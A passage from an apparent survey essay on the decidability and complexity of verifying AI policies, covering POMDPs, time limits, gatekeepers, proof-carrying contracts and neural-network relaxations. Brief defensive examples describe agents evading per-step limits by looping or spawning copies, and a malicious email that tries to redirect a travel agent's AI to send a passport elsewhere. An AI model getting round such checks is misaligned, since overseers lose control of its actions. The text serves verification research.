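Now suppose the robot must drive at least 10 times on average and never fall. If it always knew its position, it could drive until it reached the ledge, which takes 10 drives on average, and then park. With the noisy sensor, it risks falling if it drives more than once.

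Linear programming finds the best policy for a Markov decision process in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete, so using many processors at once probably can't speed it up much. They also studied agents with limited information, where the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. If the agent receives no observations, a plan is just a list of actions, and deciding whether a good enough one exists is NP-complete. With partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

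The difficulty comes from the number of histories. With two possible reports at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ histories of 100 reports, and a policy may need a different action for each. An algorithm can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, which takes little memory but possibly exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, most likely, no efficient controller can carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited computation in advance.

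A policy with a short description can still depend on its entire history, as a small program can. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the expected reward of a small policy over a finite number of steps is PP-complete. PP is a class between NP and PSPACE whose typical problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible cases have some property. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that combine an NP search with a PP check of each candidate. The linear equations avoid this difficulty only because they apply to policies with few enough memory states to list.

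### Policies with no time limit

Finding a policy for a POMDP becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for several goals, including total reward, average reward and avoiding a set of states, in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999). In a later article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, they attribute the undecidability to the agent having no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about its state.

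Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which move at random between finitely many states as they read a string. If we treat each symbol as an action, the automaton becomes a POMDP whose agent receives no information as it acts, and each string becomes a plan. Some plan then succeeds with probability above ½ exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above ½.

To show that this is undecidable, one builds an automaton that accepts only strings recording a complete, halting run of a counter machine. The automaton has to compare successive counter values, written for example as n copies of the letter a followed by m copies of b. Its finite memory can't hold n. Richard Lipton, who found one version of the proof with Anne Condon, explains in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009) how coin flips solve this. While reading the letters, the automaton plays a game between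 two sides:

- Side A gets two attempts, and wins an attempt if n + m coins all land heads.
- Side B wins if 2n coins all land heads, or if 2m other coins do.

If n = m, the sides are equally likely to win. If n = 3 and m = 5, side A's chance is about 2/256 and side B's is about 17/1024, roughly twice as large. The automaton can also use a small counter to check whether n and m have the same remainder when divided by 1,000. Unequal numbers that pass this test differ by at least 1,000, which makes side B at least 2⁹⁹⁹ times as likely to win as side A.

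Wins are rare, so the string has to repeat the record many times. The automaton waits until one side has 100 wins. If the other side has none, the automaton rejects the string, because the counter values almost certainly differ. If the counter machine halts, the automaton accepts some long enough string with probability close to 1. If the counter machine never halts, every string contains an error or an unfinished run, and the automaton almost always rejects it.

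*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) sets out this proof and two others, the oldest of which Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published in 1969. Accepting a margin of error doesn't help, because the question stays undecidable even if we know in advance that either some string has an acceptance probability above 0.99 or every string has one below 0.01. It is also undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary, so even a small environment can rule out a general method.

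If some policy reaches a goal with probability above ½, it also does so within a finite number of steps, so a search through all finite plans will eventually find one that works. But no procedure can confirm in every case that no such policy exists.

When the "goal" is a hazard, a proof that no policy reaches it with probability above 1 per cent would cover every policy that training could produce. A sound way to look for such a proof is to assume that the agent observes the full state. Extra information can't lower the highest probability that an agent could achieve, so the maximum for the fully observed MDP is an upper bound for the POMDP. A linear programme can compute this bound in polynomial time. The check is incomplete because the bound may be far above the probability that an agent with poor sensors could achieve.

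### Requirements that must hold with probability 1

Some questions about POMDPs become decidable if we ask only whether a policy succeeds with probability 1, or with any probability above zero. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) covers a broad family of requirements on infinite runs, including all the usual safety and liveness properties. If the policy may use unlimited memory, an algorithm can decide whether the robot has a policy that returns to its charger infinitely often with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide whether it has one that, with probability 1, eventually stops visiting the ledge for good.

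Unlimited memory matters because it lets a policy take smaller and smaller risks. A policy that risks failure with probability ¼, then ⅛, then 1/16 and so on can act forever with a total probability of failure below ½. A policy with finite memory can't keep shrinking its risks. Real controllers have finite memory, and Chatterjee and colleagues proved that under this restriction all the questions about probability 1 or probability above zero are EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and it lies between PSPACE and NEXP.

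They also showed how much memory a successful policy might need. For a model with three states and a requirement of the simplest kind, their bound is 2¹⁸, or about 260,000 memory values. Because the bound is finite, an algorithm can search policies up to that size and then stop. No such bound exists for thresholds such as "with probability at least 0.9", and whether a policy can meet one is undecidable even if we only consider policies with finite memory. If we fix the memory size, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and we can check each by solving linear equations. But with 10 memory values, 10 observations and 5 actions, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ policies to check.

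A simpler method would track only the set of states the agent might be in and ignore their probabilities. This can give wrong answers because the set loses information over time. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) identified models in which the method works. In these, the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again, for example because the system occasionally resets and gives a visible signal when it does. They conjecture that this is common in practice but haven't tested it. Learning the state can also take a long time, at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps in one of their examples with n + 2 states.

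### Several agents

Suppose two robots share a task, each has its own sensor, and they can't communicate. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether a good enough pair of policies exists is NEXP-complete, even when there are fewer steps than states. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the problem, whereas the corresponding results for one agent rule out such an algorithm only under an unproved assumption.

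A single agent can choose its action for each history separately. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after reports that the first never sees, so their policies must be chosen jointly across all histories.

The proof uses this to encode a large puzzle in a short task. The puzzle is to cover an n × n grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two random positions in the grid and reveals one to each robot, a bit at a time. Each robot then names a tile for its position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must match. One corner must also have a particular tile. The environment only needs to store whether the positions are equal, adjacent or at the corner, and a small automaton can work this out as the bits arrive. The robots avoid every penalty exactly when they both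 follow one correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid with about a million cells, the positions take only 40 steps to reveal.

Checking a given pair of finite-memory policies still requires only solving linear equations, but the number of equations grows with the product of the policies' memory sizes. Ten robots with 10 memory values each have 10¹⁰ combinations of memory values, not counting the environment's states.

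*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a channel which makes every observation public turns the decentralised problem back into the centralised one. Adding communication may not be enough to do this. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies restricted classes of problems, such as those where agents' actions don't affect each other's states, that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. In every class it considers, communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged.

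### Models too large to list

So far the input to the problem has been a full table of states. Engineers usually describe an environment with variables instead, and a model with 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion states. The linear equations still exist, but listing them takes time exponential in the length of the description.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman et al., 1998) shows that even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete, because the result depends on how many of the possible random outcomes are good. Finding a good sequence is NP^PP-complete, and allowing plans to loop raises the complexity to PSPACE. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that when a problem is described very compactly, finding an optimal policy can provably take more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

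The table assumes a full list of states except in the last row.

| Problem | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given finite-memory policy | Polynomial time | Linear equations |
| Find a policy for an MDP | P-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
| Find a plan with no observations, limited steps | NP-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
| Find a policy for a POMDP, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
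| Find policies for two or more agents with separate observations, limited steps | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |
| Find a finite-memory policy for a POMDP that succeeds with probability 1, no time limit | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Find a policy for a POMDP that meets a probability threshold, no time limit | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues |
| Check a fixed sequence of actions, model described by variables | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |

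### When the policy is a neural network

If the model has few enough states and the policy has no memory, a neural network adds little difficulty. One can run the network on every state, record its choices and solve the resulting equations. *COOL-MC* (2026) does this for policies that schedule maintenance of several bridges, using Storm, a program that computes probabilities in Markov models.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to language models that choose moves in small grid worlds. The tool describes each state in a prompt, reads the model's answer as an action and explores only the states that these actions can reach. Storm then checks the result. The guarantee covers the model with the same prompts and a fixed random seed, so it wouldn't carry over to a chatbot that samples its answers freely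 or remembers the conversation.

Generating text with a language model is also a random process over many steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a model's token probabilities. The method drops unlikely continuations to keep the chain small, and the paper proves a bound on the resulting error.

Verification is also harder when a network supplies the probabilities, for example by predicting from a patient's data how an illness will progress. To cover every patient in some range, the verifier has to treat both these predictions and the probabilities of the outcomes as unknowns, and multiplying them together makes the equations nonlinear. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) presents a method that solves such problems exactly for small networks but slows down as the networks get deeper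 or wider.

Nobody can list every state of a robot whose position and speed are continuous. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods into step-wise and multi-step ones. A step-wise check tests whether, in a given set of situations, the network ever chooses a forbidden action, such as driving forward with an obstacle directly ahead. This can be equivalent to checking that the policy is robust around a given state, and existing network verifiers can handle it. A step-wise check doesn't establish that the robot stays safe over time, since a series of permitted actions can still lead to a collision.

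A multi-step check tracks the set of all states the system could be in at each step. The exact set quickly becomes complicated, so tools replace it with a simpler shape that contains it, and the extra states this adds build up over time. Suppose a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees at each step. After eight steps the square is back where it started. If the tool encloses each rotated square in an upright one, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time, and after eight steps they are 16 times too long. The tool may then report a collision that can't happen.

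Engineers can use an invariant to verify an agent without following its states step by step. They look for a function, called a barrier certificate, that separates the safe states from the dangerous ones, and prove that no single step can cross from one side to the other. When the certificate is a neural network, it must also be verified, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that the approach shifts the work of verification to the certificate without removing it.

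Policies with memory are harder to verify because only some of the values that a recurrent network's hidden state can take correspond to anything the robot could have experienced. Tools that can't distinguish these values from the rest may raise false alarms. For teams of learned agents, it is also unclear when checking each agent separately is enough. For example, two robots that each enter a junction only when their own sensors show it to be empty could still collide if they enter together. Marzari and colleagues list both problems as open, along with verifying transformers, and note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks for comparing tools.

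### When the model is wrong

All of these results, including the undecidability theorems, assume a known model of the environment, but useful models are often unavailable. According to Marzari and colleagues, most methods for verifying learned policies also require the dynamics to be known or closely approximated.

In the robot example, if the sensor misses the ledge twice in ten times instead of once, the first policy's probability of falling rises from about 2.4 to 5.0 per cent. The original calculation would still be correct, but only for a better sensor than the robot has.

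Chatterjee and colleagues point out that questions about probability 1 are less sensitive, because small errors in the transition probabilities don't change the answer. The answer depends only on which transitions are possible. For example, if passers-by sometimes bump into the parked robot, the true model has a transition from the ledge to the stairs that the equations leave out, and parking there is no longer safe.

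## What do time limits and restricted designs make possible?

The undecidability theorems assume that a program can use unlimited time and memory. Real computers have limits on both, so one might object that the theorems don't apply to real AI systems.

Suppose a program has m bits of state, which include everything it can change and its current position in its code. It can be in at most 2ᵐ states. Each step depends only on the current state, so a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever. After 2ᵐ steps, it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state. If it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will, so a checker can decide whether the program ever opens the safe by running it for 2ᵐ steps.

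The objection is correct, but this check can take far too long. With 100 bits of memory (m = 100), enough to store about 12 characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

Some programs can be checked quickly. If a program counts to 2¹⁰⁰ and then opens the safe, anyone can see that from its code. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is correct for every program with m bits of state must take a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ on some program whose code is only about m bits long. Such a checker also needs more than about m bits of memory. Otherwise, a program with m bits of state could run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that may decline to answer can be much smaller than the programs it checks.

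### Running against a deadline

A time limit T makes each of the earlier requirements decidable. To check whether a program opens the safe within T steps, we run it for T steps. To check confidentiality, we run the program twice, once for each value of the secret. We replace "eventually answers every request" with "answers each of the first N requests within T steps", which takes N runs to check.

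One might hope that a clever checker could reach the same verdict sooner by reading the code. Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem, published in November 2026, shows that this is impossible in the worst case. Given a checker D, the proof constructs this program, using a standard method that gives a program access to its own code:

Run D on this program's own code with the limit T. If D outputs "permitted", open the safe. Otherwise, stop.

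If D reaches its verdict well before the deadline, the program has time to make it wrong. For example, with T = 1,024, a checker that simulates the program for 512 steps outputs "permitted" after 513 steps, and the program opens the safe at step 515. A checker that simulates all 1,024 steps outputs "permitted" at step 1,025, too late for the program to break the rule. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, this full-length checker was right at all eight time limits he tried. Seven faster checkers were wrong every time about the programs built to defeat them.

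These programs are also short. Only the number T changes from one to the next, so raising the limit to 10¹⁸ steps adds about 60 bits.

The alternative to checking a program in advance is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. This takes T steps. By the theorem, a check that always gives the correct answer can be faster than this by at most a constant factor in the worst case. A check that sometimes declines to answer can be much faster. For example, a scan could approve programs that lack the command to open the safe and decline to answer on the rest.

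Among Pérez-Acle's unsafe random programs with 24 instructions, 99 per cent opened the safe by step 21, so a short test would catch nearly all of them. But anyone can write a program that counts down from 1,000 before opening the safe at step 2,003, and a 1,024-step test would approve it. The test is reliable only if the gatekeeper also stops the program at step 1,024. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by its users, sets such a limit by giving each transaction a computation budget, so longer computations can't finish.

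Without a deadline, a sound verifier always misses some safe programs, including the program that opens the safe if it finds a certificate of its own safety. Pérez-Acle showed that this program is longer than the verifier's code by only a constant number of bits, however many rules the verifier has. He built such programs for four sound checkers that were 64 to 409 characters long, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

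This result doesn't show how common the missed programs are. Pérez-Acle applied sound methods to all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, and the methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases. For confidentiality, they decided only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status he could establish.

### Programs that always halt

In some programming languages every loop must count down to zero, so every program halts. If each program also returns an answer when it halts, its design satisfies the requirement to answer every request eventually. But these languages can't express some programs that do halt, including interpreters for themselves.

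Other requirements remain hard to verify even when a program always halts. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a version of the Goldbach program that checks one given even number and crashes if it is not the sum of two primes. This function always halts, but whether it ever crashes still depends on the conjecture.

The essay also points out that one could give any program a counter that stops each loop after 2¹⁰⁰ repetitions. The program would then always halt, but nobody would notice a difference in practice. So requiring programs to halt can't by itself make them much easier to verify, and a useful limit has to be far smaller.

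Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed restricting AI systems to designs that always halt. A later version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), suggests limits on the order of 2⁸⁰, whereas a computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ cases a second would get through 2⁸⁰ cases in two weeks.

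### Small state spaces and fixed networks

Engineers can also describe a system as a finite-state model, with a fixed list of states and the allowed moves between them. Programs called model checkers then explore the states automatically. For a fixed requirement, checking time is proportional to the number of states. According to *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, model checking is the most widely used formal verification method in industry, mainly for hardware and small embedded programs.

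The difficulty is that a short program can have a huge number of states. Even a language with only true-or-false variables and function calls, and no loops, can be hard to check:

A() = B(true) and B(false)

B(a) = C(a, true) or C(a, false)

Suppose this pattern continues through 100 functions, and the last one evaluates a formula. Each function calls the next twice, so running A can take about 2¹⁰⁰ calls. A returns true exactly when, for every a, there is a b such that, for every c, and so on, the formula is true. Deciding whether programs of this form return true is PSPACE-complete. Engineers who want a model checker to finish must therefore keep the system small or leave details out of the model.

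Fixing a network's depth and output length also makes its behaviour decidable, as earlier sections showed, though the computation required is often infeasible. The software running a language model enforces the length limit by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens. The model will then fail at tasks that need more reasoning than the limit allows. Melo and colleagues cite s1, a reasoning model that performed better when its developers added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning.

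### Filtering the output

Melo and colleagues propose an output filter in which a judge replaces unacceptable outputs, which avoids the need to verify the network. For example, the faulty driving controller accelerates when an obstacle is 10 metres away and the car is at rest. The judge for this controller rejects any output above zero when the distance is 10 metres or less, and always substitutes zero. It therefore replaces the faulty output of 2 with zero, and the car stays still. The system releases only zeros and outputs that the judge has accepted, so the car never accelerates within 10 metres of an obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights and would be the same for a network with a billion of them.

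Running the judge takes extra time, and the substitute may be less useful than a correct answer. The filter also needs an acceptable output for every input. For example, if the output must be an action that avoids a collision, the filter has nothing to release when a car is travelling at 30 metres per second with an obstacle 5 metres ahead, because no action would avoid the collision.

Nobody has a judge for most of the behaviour that people worry about. Melo and colleagues compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that block harmful outputs from language models. These classifiers learn from examples what to block, so there is no proof that they will block every harmful output.

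Putting the system in a loop can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the judge approves any payment of up to £50, and an agent keeps calling the model until the agent reports that its task is finished. The agent could then spend £500 in ten approved payments. If the judge also receives the total spent so far, it can enforce an overall limit. But the agent may never report that it is finished, in which case the judge never receives a final answer.

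Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter must cover the outermost loop, because an agent that can start new copies of itself could otherwise get a fresh count for each copy. They also suggest a reward that falls over time until stopping is always the better choice. This gives the agent a reason to stop but doesn't force it to, and training may not produce an agent that maximises its reward.

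As they acknowledge, a design that always halts makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. Someone could use the same filter with a different judge to build a provably misaligned system.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can limit how an agent acts on the world instead of limiting its computation. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language in which programs can compute anything but cannot send a message or write a file themselves. They can only propose such an action as a finite piece of data that specifies the action, its target and its details. A separate program then allows the proposal, denies it or refers it to someone else, and records the decision.

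For example, a company might allow its agent to refund up to £200 to any customer on an approved list. Checking a proposed refund takes two comparisons. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the check examines a single proposal and doesn't predict what the program will do later. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, acknowledges that such questions about finite data are trivial to decide. His contribution is a language in which programs can act only through proposals that are checked this way, a property he verified with the proof assistant Rocq.

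The proof covers the language, and an action that the policy allows could still lead to one it doesn't cover. The policy also can't determine whether the customer deserves the refund, because the proposal doesn't contain that information. A rule such as "never email personal information" requires judging what a text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of runtime checks on AI agents, notes that only a fallible judge can evaluate such a rule. The study's guarantees therefore either assume the judge's verdicts are correct or bound the risk under statistical assumptions.

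### Building from verified parts

Some properties carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. If each part outputs a number between 0 and 1 whenever its inputs are between 0 and 1, then so does a chain of such parts of any length. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a small set of proven components and operations that preserve the desired property.

Other properties don't carry over from components to the whole program. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a Goldbach function, a short loop that calls a correct primality test twice. Nobody has been able to prove that the function never crashes. The essay also cites a 2005 result that verifying systems of several finite-state components is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of components. Keeping that number small therefore probably doesn't make verification manageable in general.

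Designers can avoid this problem by choosing parts whose guarantees match what the other parts assume. This restricts them to parts and connections that have proofs, which currently rules out large trained networks unless a filter or a limited interface separates them from the rest of the system.

### Proofs supplied by the developer

A gatekeeper can also demand a proof of safety from the developer and refuse to run the program without it. This is the proof-carrying code mentioned earlier, which George Necula introduced in 1997. The developer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it.

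*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to check each action an AI agent takes before it is carried out. The parties write a contract as precise conditions that must always hold. To use a tool, the agent must supply a Lean proof that the action keeps these conditions true. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

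In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. It may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. Later, a malicious email instructs the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the agency's motive or recognize that the email is malicious.

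Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold whatever the agent does, provided that the Airlock's software and proof checker work, the contract expresses what the parties want, and the models of the tools allow for everything the tools could do. If a booking could cost more than its model allows, the agent could overspend even though every proof was valid. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that the parties choose in advance, so a proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7, and the hotel may still be bad.

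The agent's freedom to act depends on its ability to find proofs. If it can't prove that a payment stays within the budget, it can't make the payment, even if the payment would be harmless. The situation can also change while the Airlock checks a proof, so the proof has to cover the changes that could happen. A proof that allows for a longer delay is usually harder to find.

Supplied proofs can also spare a checker the computation described in the time-limit theorem, which applies to checkers that work without help. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent supply a short cryptographic certificate that its action follows a policy. The gatekeeper can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its data. However, someone still has to do the computation and construct the certificate.

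### What a gatekeeper must admit

A gatekeeper that has to classify every program correctly faces an undecidable problem, but few gatekeepers have to do this. A company might promise to run every program its staff write in a reporting language that has no command for sending data, and be required to refuse every program that sends data. It may run or refuse any other program, so it meets both requirements if it runs the programs written in the reporting language and refuses the rest. It can recognise the reporting language by reading a program's code.

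Pérez-Acle's admission theorem generalises this example. Let O be the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit and P the set of permitted programs, which includes all of O. The gatekeeper needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A meets this condition. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only has to be confirmable. This is because, given a suitable A, a gatekeeper can admit exactly the programs in A. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a suitable A.

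If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, then O = P, so A must equal P. This is the original problem of classifying every program, which is unsolvable for "never opens the safe". Making some permitted programs optional doesn't always help. If users can mark each request as mandatory or optional, and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program marked mandatory, it still has to recognise all safe programs, because any program can carry that mark.

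Pérez-Acle describes several existing mechanisms in these terms:

| Mechanism | What it admits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the Linux operating system | Extensions that it can prove safe | It rejects some safe extensions |
| Ethereum's computation budget | Any program, until its budget runs out | Long computations can't finish |
| Proof-carrying code | Programs that come with a valid proof | Developers must find proofs, and it leaves out infinitely many safe programs |
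| Trained classifier | Programs that it predicts to be safe | It must err or decline to answer on some program of about its own size |

To measure how many safe models a simple list can leave out, Pérez-Acle examined every small finite-state model of a certain kind. The list admitted only models that contain no forbidden action, so it left out safe models that contain one but never reach the state where it would happen. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, the share admitted by a list of models that publish nothing fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. An exact check is possible for models this small, so these losses come from the simplicity of the lists and not from undecidability.

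## What is gained by accepting approximate or probabilistic answers?

A gatekeeper with a simple list of approved programs rejects some safe programs in return for a quick check. A network verifier can make a similar trade by computing a set that certainly contains every output the network can produce, but may contain others too. If this set has no forbidden outputs, the network can't produce any. Otherwise the verifier returns "don't know", because the forbidden outputs in the set may be ones the network never produces. Such an over-estimate is called a relaxation or a sound abstraction.

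### Intervals

The cheapest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a lowest and a highest value. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1:

1. The input lies in [0, 1].
2. Each ReLU unit therefore outputs something in [0, 1].
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1, so the bound is [−1, 1].

The true output is always 0. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in one unit and 1 in the other. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the large errors of interval arithmetic to losing track of such dependencies between values that share an input. It reduces these errors by storing a formula for each unit for as long as possible. Here both formulas are x, so the output is x − x = 0.

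Approximation errors build up with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split a verifier across two graphics processors and had to use interval arithmetic for some of the middle layers. For networks with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds matched those of the unsplit verifier almost exactly. With four layers they were off by 2.5 to 5.6, and with six layers by 750 or more. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose can rarely prove anything.

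### The triangle

Storing a formula works only while a unit's state is known. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the unit y = ReLU(x) may be active or inactive, and no single linear formula describes it. The triangle relaxation replaces such a unit with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (x + 1)/2

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the unit. (A shape is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) For a general range from l to u, where l < 0 < u, the last inequality is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

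The triangle contains points that the unit can't produce. At x = 0 the unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows anything up to ½. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the triangle therefore gives the bound [−½, ½], while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

Replacing every undecided unit with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so the verifier solves linear programmes in polynomial time instead of considering up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Popular tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly are faster still, because they keep only one of the triangle's two lower edges and don't need to solve a linear programme.

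### The convex barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of fast verifiers can never give better bounds than the triangle relaxation. They used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds this family allows for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. For each image, they compared the largest change that the relaxation could prove would not alter the label with the smallest change that an attack found to alter it. The second was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. Weak attacks could explain some of this gap, but a gap remained when they compared the relaxation with an exact verifier.

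One way past this barrier is to consider a unit together with all the inputs that feed it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does. An example from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, shows why this helps. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound is 1.5 when both inputs are 1, but the true maximum is 1. The inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. This inequality can't be part of the triangle because the triangle involves only the difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself.

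Multi-neuron relaxations go further and find the smallest convex shape for several units at once. Researchers had hoped that considering enough units together would eventually give exact bounds for every network, but Mao and colleagues proved that it doesn't. In one of their examples, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

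The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex shape that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the network's output would be 0. But u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both units are active, so no input produces (1, 1), and the true lowest output is 1. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't prove that the output always exceeds ½, however many units it considers together in each layer. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger.

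Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Even if it covers 90 per cent of the layers, one can insert layers that copy their inputs until the troublesome parts of the network are too far apart for one relaxation to cover. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but finding it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier, and it also applies to sigmoid and tanh networks. Verifiers that need a definite answer therefore use relaxations only as a step within a search that splits the problem into cases.

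### Some network or this network

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. Consider the ramp that is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Suppose x lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of the upper network by [−1, 2], because ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. For the lower network, 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU narrows this to [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1], the exact range of the output.

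*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses steps like this ramp to show that every non-decreasing piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network with exact interval bounds. It also studies which functions networks can represent with exact bounds under other relaxations. The table combines these results with those of Mao and colleagues.

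| Function | Intervals | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any piecewise linear function of one input that never falls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The absolute value of x | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any piecewise linear function of one input | No | Open in 2023 | Yes |
| max(x₁, x₂) | No | No | Yes, for a given input region |

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that interval arithmetic gives inexact bounds on some region for every ReLU network that computes the absolute value. The function is 1 at both −1 and 1. For any such network, there is a smaller range strictly between −1 and 1 on which interval arithmetic can't exclude the output 1, although the true outputs there are all below 1.

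Most applications don't need exact bounds. To show that a network's label stays the same, the bounds only need to be tight enough to show that one class always scores highest. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves the encouraging result that for any continuous function, some network computes it almost exactly and has interval bounds almost as tight as the function's true range. But it also proves that no efficient method can build such networks in general.

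Mao and colleagues similarly show that any ReLU network can be turned into an equivalent one that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. In their two-input example, the true outputs range from 1 to 2, so we can add layers that raise anything below 1 to 1 and lower anything above 2 to 2. These layers never change the network's real output, but they remove the false value of 0 that the relaxation allowed. However, to add them we must already know the output range, which is what we wanted the verifier to find.

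The existence of an easily certified network therefore doesn't help someone who has to check a network that is already trained. It matters more to developers, who can train a network so that its bounds are tight. Baader and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best methods for doing this all used interval arithmetic and made the networks much less accurate.

### A margin of tolerance

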